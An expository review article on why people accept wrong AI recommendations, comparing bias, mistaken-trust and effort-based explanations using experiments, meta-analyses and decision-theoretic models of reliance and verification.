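# Why people agree with wrong AI answers: cognitive bias, mistaken trust or a choice about effort

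## What overreliance is and why it became a puzzle

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers study it mostly in AI-assisted decision-making, where a system recommends an answer and a person has the final say. Hospitals can use such systems to predict which patients will soon return, and judges deciding on bail can see an estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. The person is there partly to catch the system's mistakes, and a doctor who signs off on an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms may miss one. That example comes from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), whose definition of overreliance also includes inappropriately handing a decision to an AI.

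One explanation for why people agree with wrong AI answers is that human thinking has built-in errors, such as a pull towards whatever answer comes first (the bias account). Another is that people hold wrong beliefs about how accurate the AI is, or how accurate they are themselves (the trust account). A third is that people know the AI can be wrong but decide that checking is not worth the effort (the effort account). Telling people the AI's error rate should help a good deal if the trust account is right, but it may do almost nothing if the bias account is right.

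### Four outcomes

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from an AI, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one are both appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can count. The two can differ, for example when someone distrusts a system but has to use it.

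Suppose an AI gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Its users accept 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When they reject a wrong answer, they replace it with the right one.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 76 correct decisions | 12 wrong decisions (overreliance) |
| Person rejects | 4 wrong decisions (underreliance) | 8 correct decisions |

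The team gets 76 + 8 = 84 cases right. If people accepted only 40% of the wrong answers, they would correct 12 instead of 8, and the team would get 88. Researchers call a team's performance complementary when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Both teams here beat the AI's 80, so both are complementary if the people would get 75 on their own, but only the second is if they would get 86.

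In general, let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that people accept, o the share of its wrong answers that people accept (the overreliance rate), and c the share of rejected wrong answers that people then get right. With two possible answers c is 1; with more it can be lower. Then

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o) × c.

The team beats the AI only if the mistakes people fix, (1 − p)(1 − o)c, outnumber the right answers they spoil, p(1 − a). In the example, people spoil 4 answers, so they come out ahead as long as they accept fewer than 80% of the wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and a stays at 95%, people spoil 4.75 answers per hundred and have only 5 mistakes to fix, so they must accept fewer than 5% of the wrong answers to beat the AI. A more accurate AI therefore makes complementary performance much harder to reach, even if people behave as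 before.

Counting every agreement with a wrong answer overstates the AI's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake unaided. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some such multi-step procedure. However, answering first may change how people treat the advice. An overreliance rate above zero is also not by itself evidence of a mistake in reasoning, because someone who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones may do best by accepting them all. Judging whether people are irrational therefore requires a rational benchmark, meaning what a person who used all the available information correctly would have done.

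### How well teams do

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On the measures the experimenters chose, human-AI teams did much better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

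Results varied widely around this average. When people chose among fixed options, the team's gap to the better partner was −0.27. When they created open-ended work, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 results and its interval, −0.09 to 0.48, included zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether the human or the AI was stronger alone mattered more. Teams outperformed both partners when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

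Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They guess that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

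The negative average reflects underreliance as well as overreliance, although many discussions read it as a measure of overreliance alone. By the arithmetic above, a person who accepted every answer would overrely as much as anyone can, yet would score exactly what the AI scores. To score below the AI, as the hotel-review teams did, people must reject right answers more often than they fix wrong ones. The losses in tasks where the AI is stronger therefore come partly from underreliance, and partly from overreliance, which keeps the number of fixes low. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Beyond AI advice* that people often ignore accurate advice and also rely too much on inaccurate advice. Where the human is stronger, overreliance alone can cause the losses, because people give up answers that they would have got right.

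Most of those experiments used older, specialised systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), in which AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As in that set, human-AI teams do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

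The second figure deserves more caution than the first. It is based on the 171 results, from 54 experiments, that included a measure of the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outlying experiments. The authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage by hand. They also found that the AI outperformed humans mainly on decision tasks and performed about as well as they did on creation tasks. This casts some doubt on the 2024 split by task type, because part of the apparent effect of the task may have come from whether the human or the AI was stronger.

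### Why explanations were supposed to help

If people accept wrong answers because they cannot see how the system reached them, showing them its reasons should help. A wrong answer should come with a bad reason, which people would notice when they read it. This was a main argument for explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making a system's outputs understandable to people. Early experiments seemed to support it, since teams did better when the AI explained its recommendations.

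In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) saw a flaw in that evidence. In the experiments they surveyed, the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on deceptive reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the team 74.6%. With such a gap, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise the team's score, whether or not it helps them understand anything. A fair test needs an AI about as accurate as the people, so that agreeing blindly doesn't raise the score.

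They built one, with 1,626 recruits from an online labour market and three tasks. In two, people judged whether reviews were mostly positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and Amazon book reviews in the other. Each participant judged 50 reviews, which the experimenters picked so that the AI was right on 84%, close to the 87% and 85% that unaided people had reached in pilots. The third task was 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

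Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence (its estimated chance of being right), and the rest saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by one of the researchers or by software that estimates which words affected the classifier's output. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument. One version gave reasons only for the recommended answer, another for the top two answers, and a third switched between these depending on the AI's confidence.

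Participants had reasons to try to answer correctly. They learned after each review whether they had been right, and they earned five cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so participants who always copied it could not earn a bonus.

Later accounts tend to leave out that every kind of team achieved complementary performance, meaning it did better than either the AI or people alone. On beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence averaged 89%, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. When participants also saw reasons for the recommended answer, they averaged 88%, a difference well within chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either.

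On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, though, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's errors there, so participants learned to rely on it less. But the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews and seven of the 20 LSAT questions, so a few unusual items could shift the results on wrong answers quite a bit.

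### What experimenters have found since

The finding also holds for language models, with complications. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight obscure yes-or-no style questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with 67.2% of the right ones and 78.2% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation raised agreement to 78.2% for right answers and 82.8% for wrong ones.

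(Agreement was higher for wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot got right. Many participants would have been wrong without Theta, which is the measurement problem described above.)

Links to sources had a different effect from explanations. With links and no explanation, agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%, while agreement with right answers rose to 73.4%. People clicked a link in only about 28% of those cases, but a ten-point drop would require only about a third of the clickers to change their minds. With both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was back up at 76.9%. People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve happened to do.

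Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what people do when they cannot check an answer. High school graduates judged AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Without an explanation, they accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Adding the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates on the way to an answer) raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, at 54.0%. With an explanation that argued only for the answer, acceptance was 74.0% for right answers and 58.0% for wrong ones.

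The paper concludes that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but its figures show that acceptance rose mostly for right answers. Explanations that argued both sides did best, with people accepting 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. Each condition had 25 people judging four wrong answers each, so each percentage is based on about a hundred judgments, and a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Unlike the overreliance rate, it can fall merely because people accept more right answers.

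Across many experiments, explanations of the older kind have almost no net effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles and found a gain of g = 0.09 over AI advice without explanations. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the soundest methods, and 0.28 in those with the weakest. An average near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. Haag's figure does not distinguish between these possibilities. A trade-press report, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a case outside the usual online tasks. Reviewers of real proposals to a social impact competition made better decisions with AI recommendations alone. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendations more often but did not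 improve their decisions.

Two findings suggest that the failure is not universal. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked which experiments in the 74 papers of the 2024 meta-analysis had told participants the correct answer after each case. Only ten did so in any condition. Explanations without this feedback were associated with teams doing worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (g = 0.30), although the interval included zero. No experiment had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the difference. For example, in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, teams that received feedback beat both the human and the AI alone, with or without explanations.

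*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of maze experiments in which explanations did reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was quick to check.

The puzzle now is mainly why explanations fail in some settings and work in others, and the three accounts offer different answers.

### Three accounts and what each predicts

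All of them borrow from dual-process theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered. The theory divides thinking into two kinds. Fast thinking is automatic and intuitive, and relies on shortcuts that usually serve well but also produce systematic errors. Slow thinking is deliberate and tiring, and can overrule fast thinking. Most real judgments mix the two. When someone accepts a wrong answer that a little deliberation would have exposed, the question is why they didn't deliberate, or why deliberating didn't work.

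On the bias account, people anchor on the AI's answer, meaning that they start from the first answer they see and adjust too little, and an explanation strengthens this effect. Bansal and colleagues raised this possibility about their own design, which showed participants the recommendation before they had formed a view. If the account is right in its strict form, making answers easier to check should change little, because people either never start a check or interpret the evidence in light of the answer they already have. Higher pay should also change little, because people did not choose the error and wanting to be right does not remove it. Knowing that the AI is right 80% of the time should not do much to reduce anchoring on a particular answer either. A cognitive forcing function should help, because it is a design feature that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer,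 for instance by having them answer first. A softer version of the account, in which motivated people can correct part of the bias, predicts some response to pay and is therefore harder to distinguish from the rival accounts.

The trust account attributes overreliance to mistaken beliefs. Someone who thinks a system is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%, or who underrates their own ability, will accept too many of its answers even if they reason well from those beliefs. An explanation can add to the mistake merely by being present, if people take the ability to give reasons as a sign of competence. Making answers easier to check should make little difference at first, because people who expect no errors have no reason to look for them, though the checks they do make would gradually correct their beliefs. Offering a bonus for correct answers should also do little, and might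 even backfire, because people who believe the AI is better than they are will agree with it to earn the bonus. Learning the AI's true accuracy should matter more, reducing overreliance among people who had overrated the AI and increasing it among those who had underrated it.

The effort account, set out most fully by Vasconcelos and colleagues, treats acceptance as a choice. They point out that people rarely send an automatic suggested reply to an important email from their boss, which would be odd if overreliance were inevitable. In their view, people weigh the time and mental effort of checking (the verification cost) against the value to them of a correct answer, perhaps without being aware of it. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do saves no effort, so people ignore its content. Making checking easier or paying more for accuracy should therefore reduce overreliance.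 Information about the AI's accuracy matters because people are likely to gain more from checking an AI that errs more often. In the beer experiment, where each review was worth five cents and the AI erred on 16% of them, a perfect check earned less than one cent on average, excluding bonuses for high scores.

| | Checking becomes cheaper | Pay for accuracy rises | People learn the AI's true accuracy |
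|---|---|---|---|
| Bias account | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Trust account | Little change at first | Little change, perhaps more overreliance | Falls if they had overrated the AI, rises if they had underrated it |
| Effort account | Falls | Falls | Falls if the AI is worse than they thought, rises if it is better |

Vasconcelos and colleagues state predictions only for the effort account. The predictions in the other two rows follow from the mechanisms and are stricter than some defenders of those accounts might accept. The last column does not separate trust from effort, so an experimenter who wants to do that has to change how hard checking is, or change the pay, while keeping beliefs about the AI constant. A null result for pay is also hard to interpret, because a bonus cannot help people who have no way of finding the error.

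Most of the early experimenters changed the AI's explanations, which doesn't cleanly test whether people agree because of cognitive bias, mistaken trust or a choice about effort. The highlighted words in the beer reviews, for example, drew attention to evidence for the AI's answer, which could strengthen anchoring on that answer. They may also have made the AI look competent. They also saved reading. Of the beer participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% said they had used them to get through the text faster. One participant, after getting several reviews wrong, "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI's name). That participant may have decided that Marvin was the better judge of beer reviews, or may have been relieved to stop reading them.

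## When following fallible advice is rational

Researchers compute the overreliance rate only from cases where the AI was wrong, but the person deciding doesn't know which cases those are. If someone gets 60% of cases right alone and their AI gets 99.999% right, it is sensible for them to accept the AI's answer whenever they are unsure. Yet if they accept it every time, their overreliance rate is 100%, because they also accept each of the AI's rare mistakes.

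*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of grading a person's reliance on AI. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted the answer when the AI was more likely to be right than they were, and rejected it otherwise. Fok and Weld argue for grading the strategy because outcomes depend partly on luck. In their example, an AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, but one defaults. Graded by outcome, accepting the AI's prediction was appropriate for one borrower and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

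Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make the same point about weather forecasts in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. Someone who takes an umbrella after a forecast of likely rain has decided well if that was the best choice given the forecast and how bad getting wet would be, even if it stays dry.

Accepting an output is a mistake when one's own judgment was more likely to be right, whether or not the output is correct. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis but drops it for the suggestion of a system that is right 70% of the time on such patients. That is a bad decision, but if the system happens to be right, the overreliance rate will not include it. Researchers use "overreliance" to mean both this kind of bad decision and the acceptance of wrong outputs, which causes a lot of confusion.

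Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported the overreliance rate. Nine reported a newer measure, relative self-reliance, which is how often people kept their answer when they had started out right and the AI was wrong. This excludes mistakes that people would have made unaided. But the score still depends on whether the final answer was right, so someone with good reason to defer to the AI will score badly.

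Accepting all of an AI's right answers and none of its wrong ones doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them see at once whether it is right. If both accept only its right answers, the person who gets 80% right alone will reach 82%, and the person who gets 50% right alone will reach only 55%.

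### What an experiment must tell its participants

Participants can only meet a rational benchmark if they have the information it uses. According to Hullman and colleagues, they need some idea of how common each outcome is and how the AI's output relates to the truth, which they could get from a set of past cases with the correct answers. They also need to know how the experimenter will score their decisions. Otherwise participants will guess at different goals, and comparing their answers means little.

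Hullman and colleagues then checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants in at least one condition enough information to support such a claim.

This means we can't tell from the other 29 studies whether their participants were rational. If participants aren't told how accurate an AI is, for example, they may reasonably guess 90% when the true figure is 70%, and then accept many wrong answers without any error in their thinking. The stricter standard also has a drawback, because people outside the laboratory rarely know how accurate their tools are. An experiment that tells participants everything may show little about how they behave when they have to find out for themselves.

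### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

People often know more about an AI than its average accuracy. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, experienced photographers usually let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how well people use this kind of knowledge.

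They assume that the person has their own answer and then chooses between it and the AI's. The choice matters only when the two answers differ. The rational baseline is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. The rational benchmark is the score from choosing case by case with perfect use of everything the person can see.

In a hypothetical set of 100 reviews, a person and an AI disagree about whether each review is positive, so exactly one of them is right each time. Half of the reviews are plain and half are sarcastic. The AI is right on 80% of the plain ones and 30% of the sarcastic ones. Always following the AI gives 40 + 15 = 55 right answers and never following it gives 45, so the baseline is the better result, 55. A rational person who can recognise sarcasm follows the AI only on the plain reviews and gets 40 + 35 = 75. Even this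 person accepts 10 of the AI's 45 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 22%.

A less careful person might follow the AI on 35 plain reviews and 25 sarcastic ones, and get 56 right on average. That is 60 times in total, when a rational person would follow it 50 times. To see how much this matters, Guo and colleagues work out the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does.

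| | Times the AI is followed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline (always follow the AI) | 100 | 55 |
| Rational benchmark | 50 | 75 |
| Best possible use of 60 acceptances | 60 | 71 |
| The less careful person | 60 | 56 |

People lose 4 right answers (75 − 71) by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They lose another 15 (71 − 56) by following it on the wrong reviews, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Dividing each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 20, gives 0.2 and 0.75, which researchers can compare across experiments.

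Guo and colleagues applied this method to the LSAT questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found a similar pattern. In every condition, participants followed the AI more often than a rational person would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. The teams beat both the AI alone and people alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Telling these participants to trust the AI less in general would hardly have helped them.

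The measured discrimination loss partly reflects knowledge that no participant could have had, so its size is uncertain. Every question was different, so Guo and colleagues could not observe how often the AI was right on identical questions. In their main analysis, they treated the results in the data as the true probabilities, which gives the rational person something close to hindsight. They call this an upper bound. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held.

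The method also shows when an experiment gives people little room to improve on the AI. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's own score. The lack of complementary performance is therefore weak evidence about how people reason, although participants did worse than they would have by always agreeing with the AI. Those who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw heatmap explanations, but about the same reliance loss. This is surprising, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review. Perhaps knowing the figure lets people keep their own answer only when their confidence is higher than the AI's accuracy.

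Discrimination loss shows that people lose points by failing to tell good advice from bad, but not why they fail. They may anchor on the advice, lack the knowledge to judge it, or never have looked closely. The benchmark also ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Someone who skims the reviews to save time will score below it, even if the time is worth more to them than the points.

### When solving the problem costs effort

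Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add the cost of effort. In their model, a person sees the AI's answer and its chance of being right, and then either accepts it or solves the problem alone. Let P_AI be the AI's chance of being right and P_H the person's chance if they solve the problem. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong answer costs a penalty β, and solving costs effort worth λ. The expected values are

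accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solving: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ.

Collecting the terms turns these into P_AI × (γ + β) − β and P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. The −β is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Dividing what remains by γ + β shows that a rational person accepts if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

A person who doesn't mind the effort of working out an answer should accept the AI's answer whenever it is at least as likely to be right as their own. Any reluctance to make the effort lowers how accurate the AI needs to be, and lowers it more when less is at stake.

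Suppose the person would be right 85% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving takes effort worth $0.02, and there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

| Reward for a right answer | Expected value of accepting | Expected value of solving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.400 | $0.405 | Solve |
| $0.01 | $0.008 | −$0.0115 | Accept |

With a reward of $0.50, accepting the AI's answer is rational only if the AI's accuracy is at least 0.85 − 0.02/0.50 = 0.81, and its accuracy of 0.80 is just too low. With a reward of $0.01, the effort costs twice as much as a right answer earns, so the person should accept even though they know they are better at the task than the AI. The choice switches at $0.40, where the person's extra five percentage points of accuracy are worth exactly the $0.02 that the effort costs. A penalty for a wrong answer has the same effect as a reward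 of the same size for a right one, because only their sum matters. With a reward of $0.01 and a penalty of $0.40, the sum is $0.41, so solving is again the better choice.

Holstein and colleagues call accepting in such cases overreliance, and argue that it comes from the incentives, not from a defect in the person. But the reward and penalty in the rule are those faced by the person deciding. If a missed diagnosis harms the patient much more than the doctor, the doctor may make a rational choice that is terrible for the patient. Holstein and colleagues are most concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make effort more burdensome and the rewards may not reflect the value of independent judgment.

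The rule also shows why it is hard to tell from a single acceptance what caused it. At a reward of $0.45, a person with correct beliefs would solve the problem. Someone who wrongly believes that the AI is right 90% of the time would accept its answer, and so would someone with correct beliefs who finds the task more tiring, so that solving it costs them $0.03. If the reward rose to $0.70, the person who finds the task more tiring would solve the problem, but the person with the mistaken belief would still accept the AI's answer. This is one reason researchers, including Holstein and colleagues, run experiments on pay.

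The model assumes that people know P_H before they start, but often they can't tell how likely they are to solve a problem until they have tried, and by then they have spent some of the effort. The model also includes only two choices, accepting the answer or working without it, while most people who doubt an AI's answer will look it over first.

### Checking as a third option

Checking an AI's answers can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate the AI is. In an example with invented numbers, a person corrects 60% of the AI's errors but also wrongly overturns 5% of its right answers. If the AI is 80% accurate, then out of 100 answers the person fixes 0.60 × 20 = 12 and spoils 0.05 × 80 = 4, so accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, to 88%. If the AI is 95% accurate, the person fixes 0.60 × 5 = 3 and spoils 0.05 × 95 = 4.75, so accuracy falls by 1.75 points, to 93.25%.

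| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 100 | Right answers spoiled per 100 | Change from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 4 | +8 points |
| 95% | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 points |

With this skill at checking, the gains and losses from checking cancel out when the AI is about 92% accurate. Above that, a rational person would not check even if it took no effort. Below it, they would check only if the stakes were high enough. For example, if a check costs $0.02, an 8-point gain in accuracy is worthwhile only when the reward and the penalty add up to more than $0.25.

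A better AI can therefore raise measured overreliance among perfectly rational people. When the AI is 80% accurate and the stakes justify checking, they check everything and accept 40% of its wrong answers, which is their overreliance rate. When it is 95% accurate, they stop checking and the rate rises to 100%. Yet their decisions improve from 88% right to 95%, and the number of wrong answers they accept falls from 8 per hundred to 5. A researcher who looked only at the overreliance rate could easily conclude that the better AI had made people careless.

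The result assumes that checking works equally well for both systems. A better AI may make errors that are harder to spot, and then checking would stop being worthwhile even sooner. If the person never overturned a right answer, checking would always improve accuracy, and only the effort involved could justify skipping it.

People can also check only some answers. Fok and Weld describe an AI that almost never gives a false positive, so a person can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones. An average accuracy of 95% doesn't justify accepting an answer that a person can see is doubtful. If the 95% accurate AI gives reliable confidence estimates, checking the answers with only 60% confidence would still improve accuracy. By the same arithmetic, the person would fix 24 of every hundred such answers and spoil 3.

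### Attention as something to spend

So far the quality of a check has been fixed, but people can also choose how closely to look and what to look for. Economists study this choice with models of rational inattention, which began with the work of Christopher Sims. In these models, a person starts with beliefs about what might be true, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. They stop looking when learning more would take more effort than it is worth. On this view, even anchoring could be an efficient shortcut if the effort of moving further from the first answer outweighs the benefit of fewer errors.

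The usual measure of effort is based on Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a person is certain and highest when every possibility looks equally likely. On this measure, the effort of looking into something is proportional to how much it is expected to reduce entropy. Going from a 50% chance to certainty therefore takes more effort than going from 90% to certainty.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use such a model in *Human and Machine* to study what happens when a machine gives a person accurate but sometimes incomplete information that takes no mental effort to obtain. They prove that the machine's input always improves the person's overall accuracy. It may make some kinds of error more common, such as false positives, so a rise in one kind of error after an AI is introduced is not by itself evidence of a bias.

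They also find that the machine can make people think harder, and that this happens when people are under the most strain, such as from time pressure or multitasking. For example, a busy person might ignore a case that looks 95% certain to be harmless, but investigate it once the machine's input lowers that figure to 60%.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, extend the result on accuracy. They distinguish the quality of a person's final decision from what the person gains after subtracting the effort of reaching it. An employer or a patient usually cares only about the quality. Chen and colleagues prove that if there are only two possible states of the world, such as guilty or innocent, AI advice never lowers the average quality of a rational person's decisions. This holds for any set of actions and payoffs, and for any measure of effort that depends on the expected reduction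 in uncertainty, such as the entropy cost.

Suppose someone investigates until they are 90% sure of one answer or the other. If the AI's advice leaves them 70% sure, they will keep investigating until they reach 90%, as they would have without it. If the advice makes them 95% sure, they will stop at once, but they will already be surer than they would have been alone. Either way, their decision will be at least as good on average as it would have been without the advice.

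The acceptance rule can give a different result because its model treats effort differently. In the earlier example, a person earning $0.30 per right answer would solve the problem without an AI and be right 85% of the time. With the AI, they would accept its answer and be right 80% of the time, even if the question had only two possible answers. Holstein and colleagues assume that solving takes the same effort no matter what the person already knows. In the model of Chen and colleagues, people can learn a little at a time, and they have less left to learn after the AI's advice. Real tasks often require some fixed effort, such as opening a patient's file or rereading a contract, so the guarantee for two states is less reliable in practice.

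### How correct advice can lead to worse decisions

With three possible states, the guarantee fails even if people can learn a little at a time. Chen and colleagues show this with the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient may have a low-risk condition that treatment helps slightly, a condition that treatment makes worse, or a severe condition that treatment helps a lot. Not treating has a value of 0 in every case.

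| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44.5% | 0% |
| Made worse by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 85.6% | 100% |

Without an AI, treating everyone would do more harm than good, so the doctor investigates first. Reaching certainty would take too much effort, so the doctor stops short of it and treats patients at the rates in the table. These decisions have an average value of 0.364, or 0.120 after subtracting 0.244 for the effort of investigating.

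Now an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor immediately treats the 10% of patients it flags and gains 3 for each. For the other 90%, the doctor knows only that the condition isn't severe. A third of these patients are low-risk, and treatment would harm the other two thirds. The doctor neither investigates nor treats anyone in this 90%, so the decisions are worth an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300.

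The quality of decisions has fallen by 17.6%, although the AI has made no mistakes and the doctor has acted rationally. The doctor's net payoff has risen from 0.120 to 0.300 because there is no longer any effort to subtract. The loss falls on the low-risk patients, many of whom used to get a treatment that helped them. Based on the treatment rates in the table, their loss is 0.133 on average, while the gains from treating every severe patient and no longer harming anyone total only 0.069.

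The doctor stops investigating because the AI has already done the most valuable part of the work. Before the advice, one investigation could identify severe patients, worth 3 each, as well as low-risk patients, worth 1 each. Once the AI has ruled out a severe condition, further investigation offers only a one-in-three chance of a benefit of 1. Finding out for certain would therefore be worth 0.33 on average, but the effort, measured by entropy, would be 0.64.

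A less thorough investigation isn't worthwhile either. With this cost, and with not treating as the default, investigating is worthwhile only if the average of e^v over the patient's possible conditions is greater than 1, where v is the value of treating. The average is about 2.85 before the advice, but it falls to (1/3) × e + (2/3) × e^−3, or about 0.94, after the AI rules out a severe condition.

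The doctor never accepts a wrong output, so this is not overreliance, and an experimenter who measured only overreliance would miss the harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that organisations using AI should also record how often people order further tests, review records and verify answers.

Their example proves that such harm is possible but doesn't show how common it is. They chose the numbers to produce the harm, although they show that it persists when those numbers change slightly. In another example, staff sort cases into three important categories and one routine category. AI advice draws their attention towards the routine one, and decision quality falls by only about 0.6%. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with entropy costs, the harm can't occur in any task where people must name the correct category and every right answer is worth the same, however many categories there are.

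Many laboratory tasks pay the same amount for every right answer. If people do worse with an AI than without it in such a task, then under this model the reason can't be a rational choice about attention. Experimenters have to look for mistaken beliefs, biases or a different kind of burden of effort than the model assumes.

None of these models can explain why a team would do worse on average than its AI alone, if people know how accurate the AI is and only want to score well with little effort. They could match the AI by accepting every answer, which takes no effort, so rational people would do more only if it improved their score. Yet in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average team did worse than the AI in tasks where the AI was stronger. Saving effort doesn't explain why people rejected so many right answers, but their beliefs might, since many of them may never have learned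 how accurate the AI was. In most of the studies that Hullman and colleagues faulted, participants lacked the information that a rational person would have needed to make the best decision.

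## Bias: anchoring and automation bias

According to the bias account, someone can know how accurate an AI is, want to be right, and still accept an answer that their own evidence contradicts. The usual explanation is anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. The wheel stopped at either 10 or 65, and participants then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Researchers have since looked for anchoring in people who use AI, including online workers, pathologists and radiologists.

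A person who sees an AI's answer before forming their own would likely start by asking whether it could be right, then notice mainly the evidence that supports it. Contrary evidence would move them away from the answer, but adjusting takes effort, so they would stop once they reached an answer that seemed plausible. On a yes-or-no question, they may stop before rejecting the AI's answer. At the extreme, they never form a view of their own, which some researchers call cognitive surrender.

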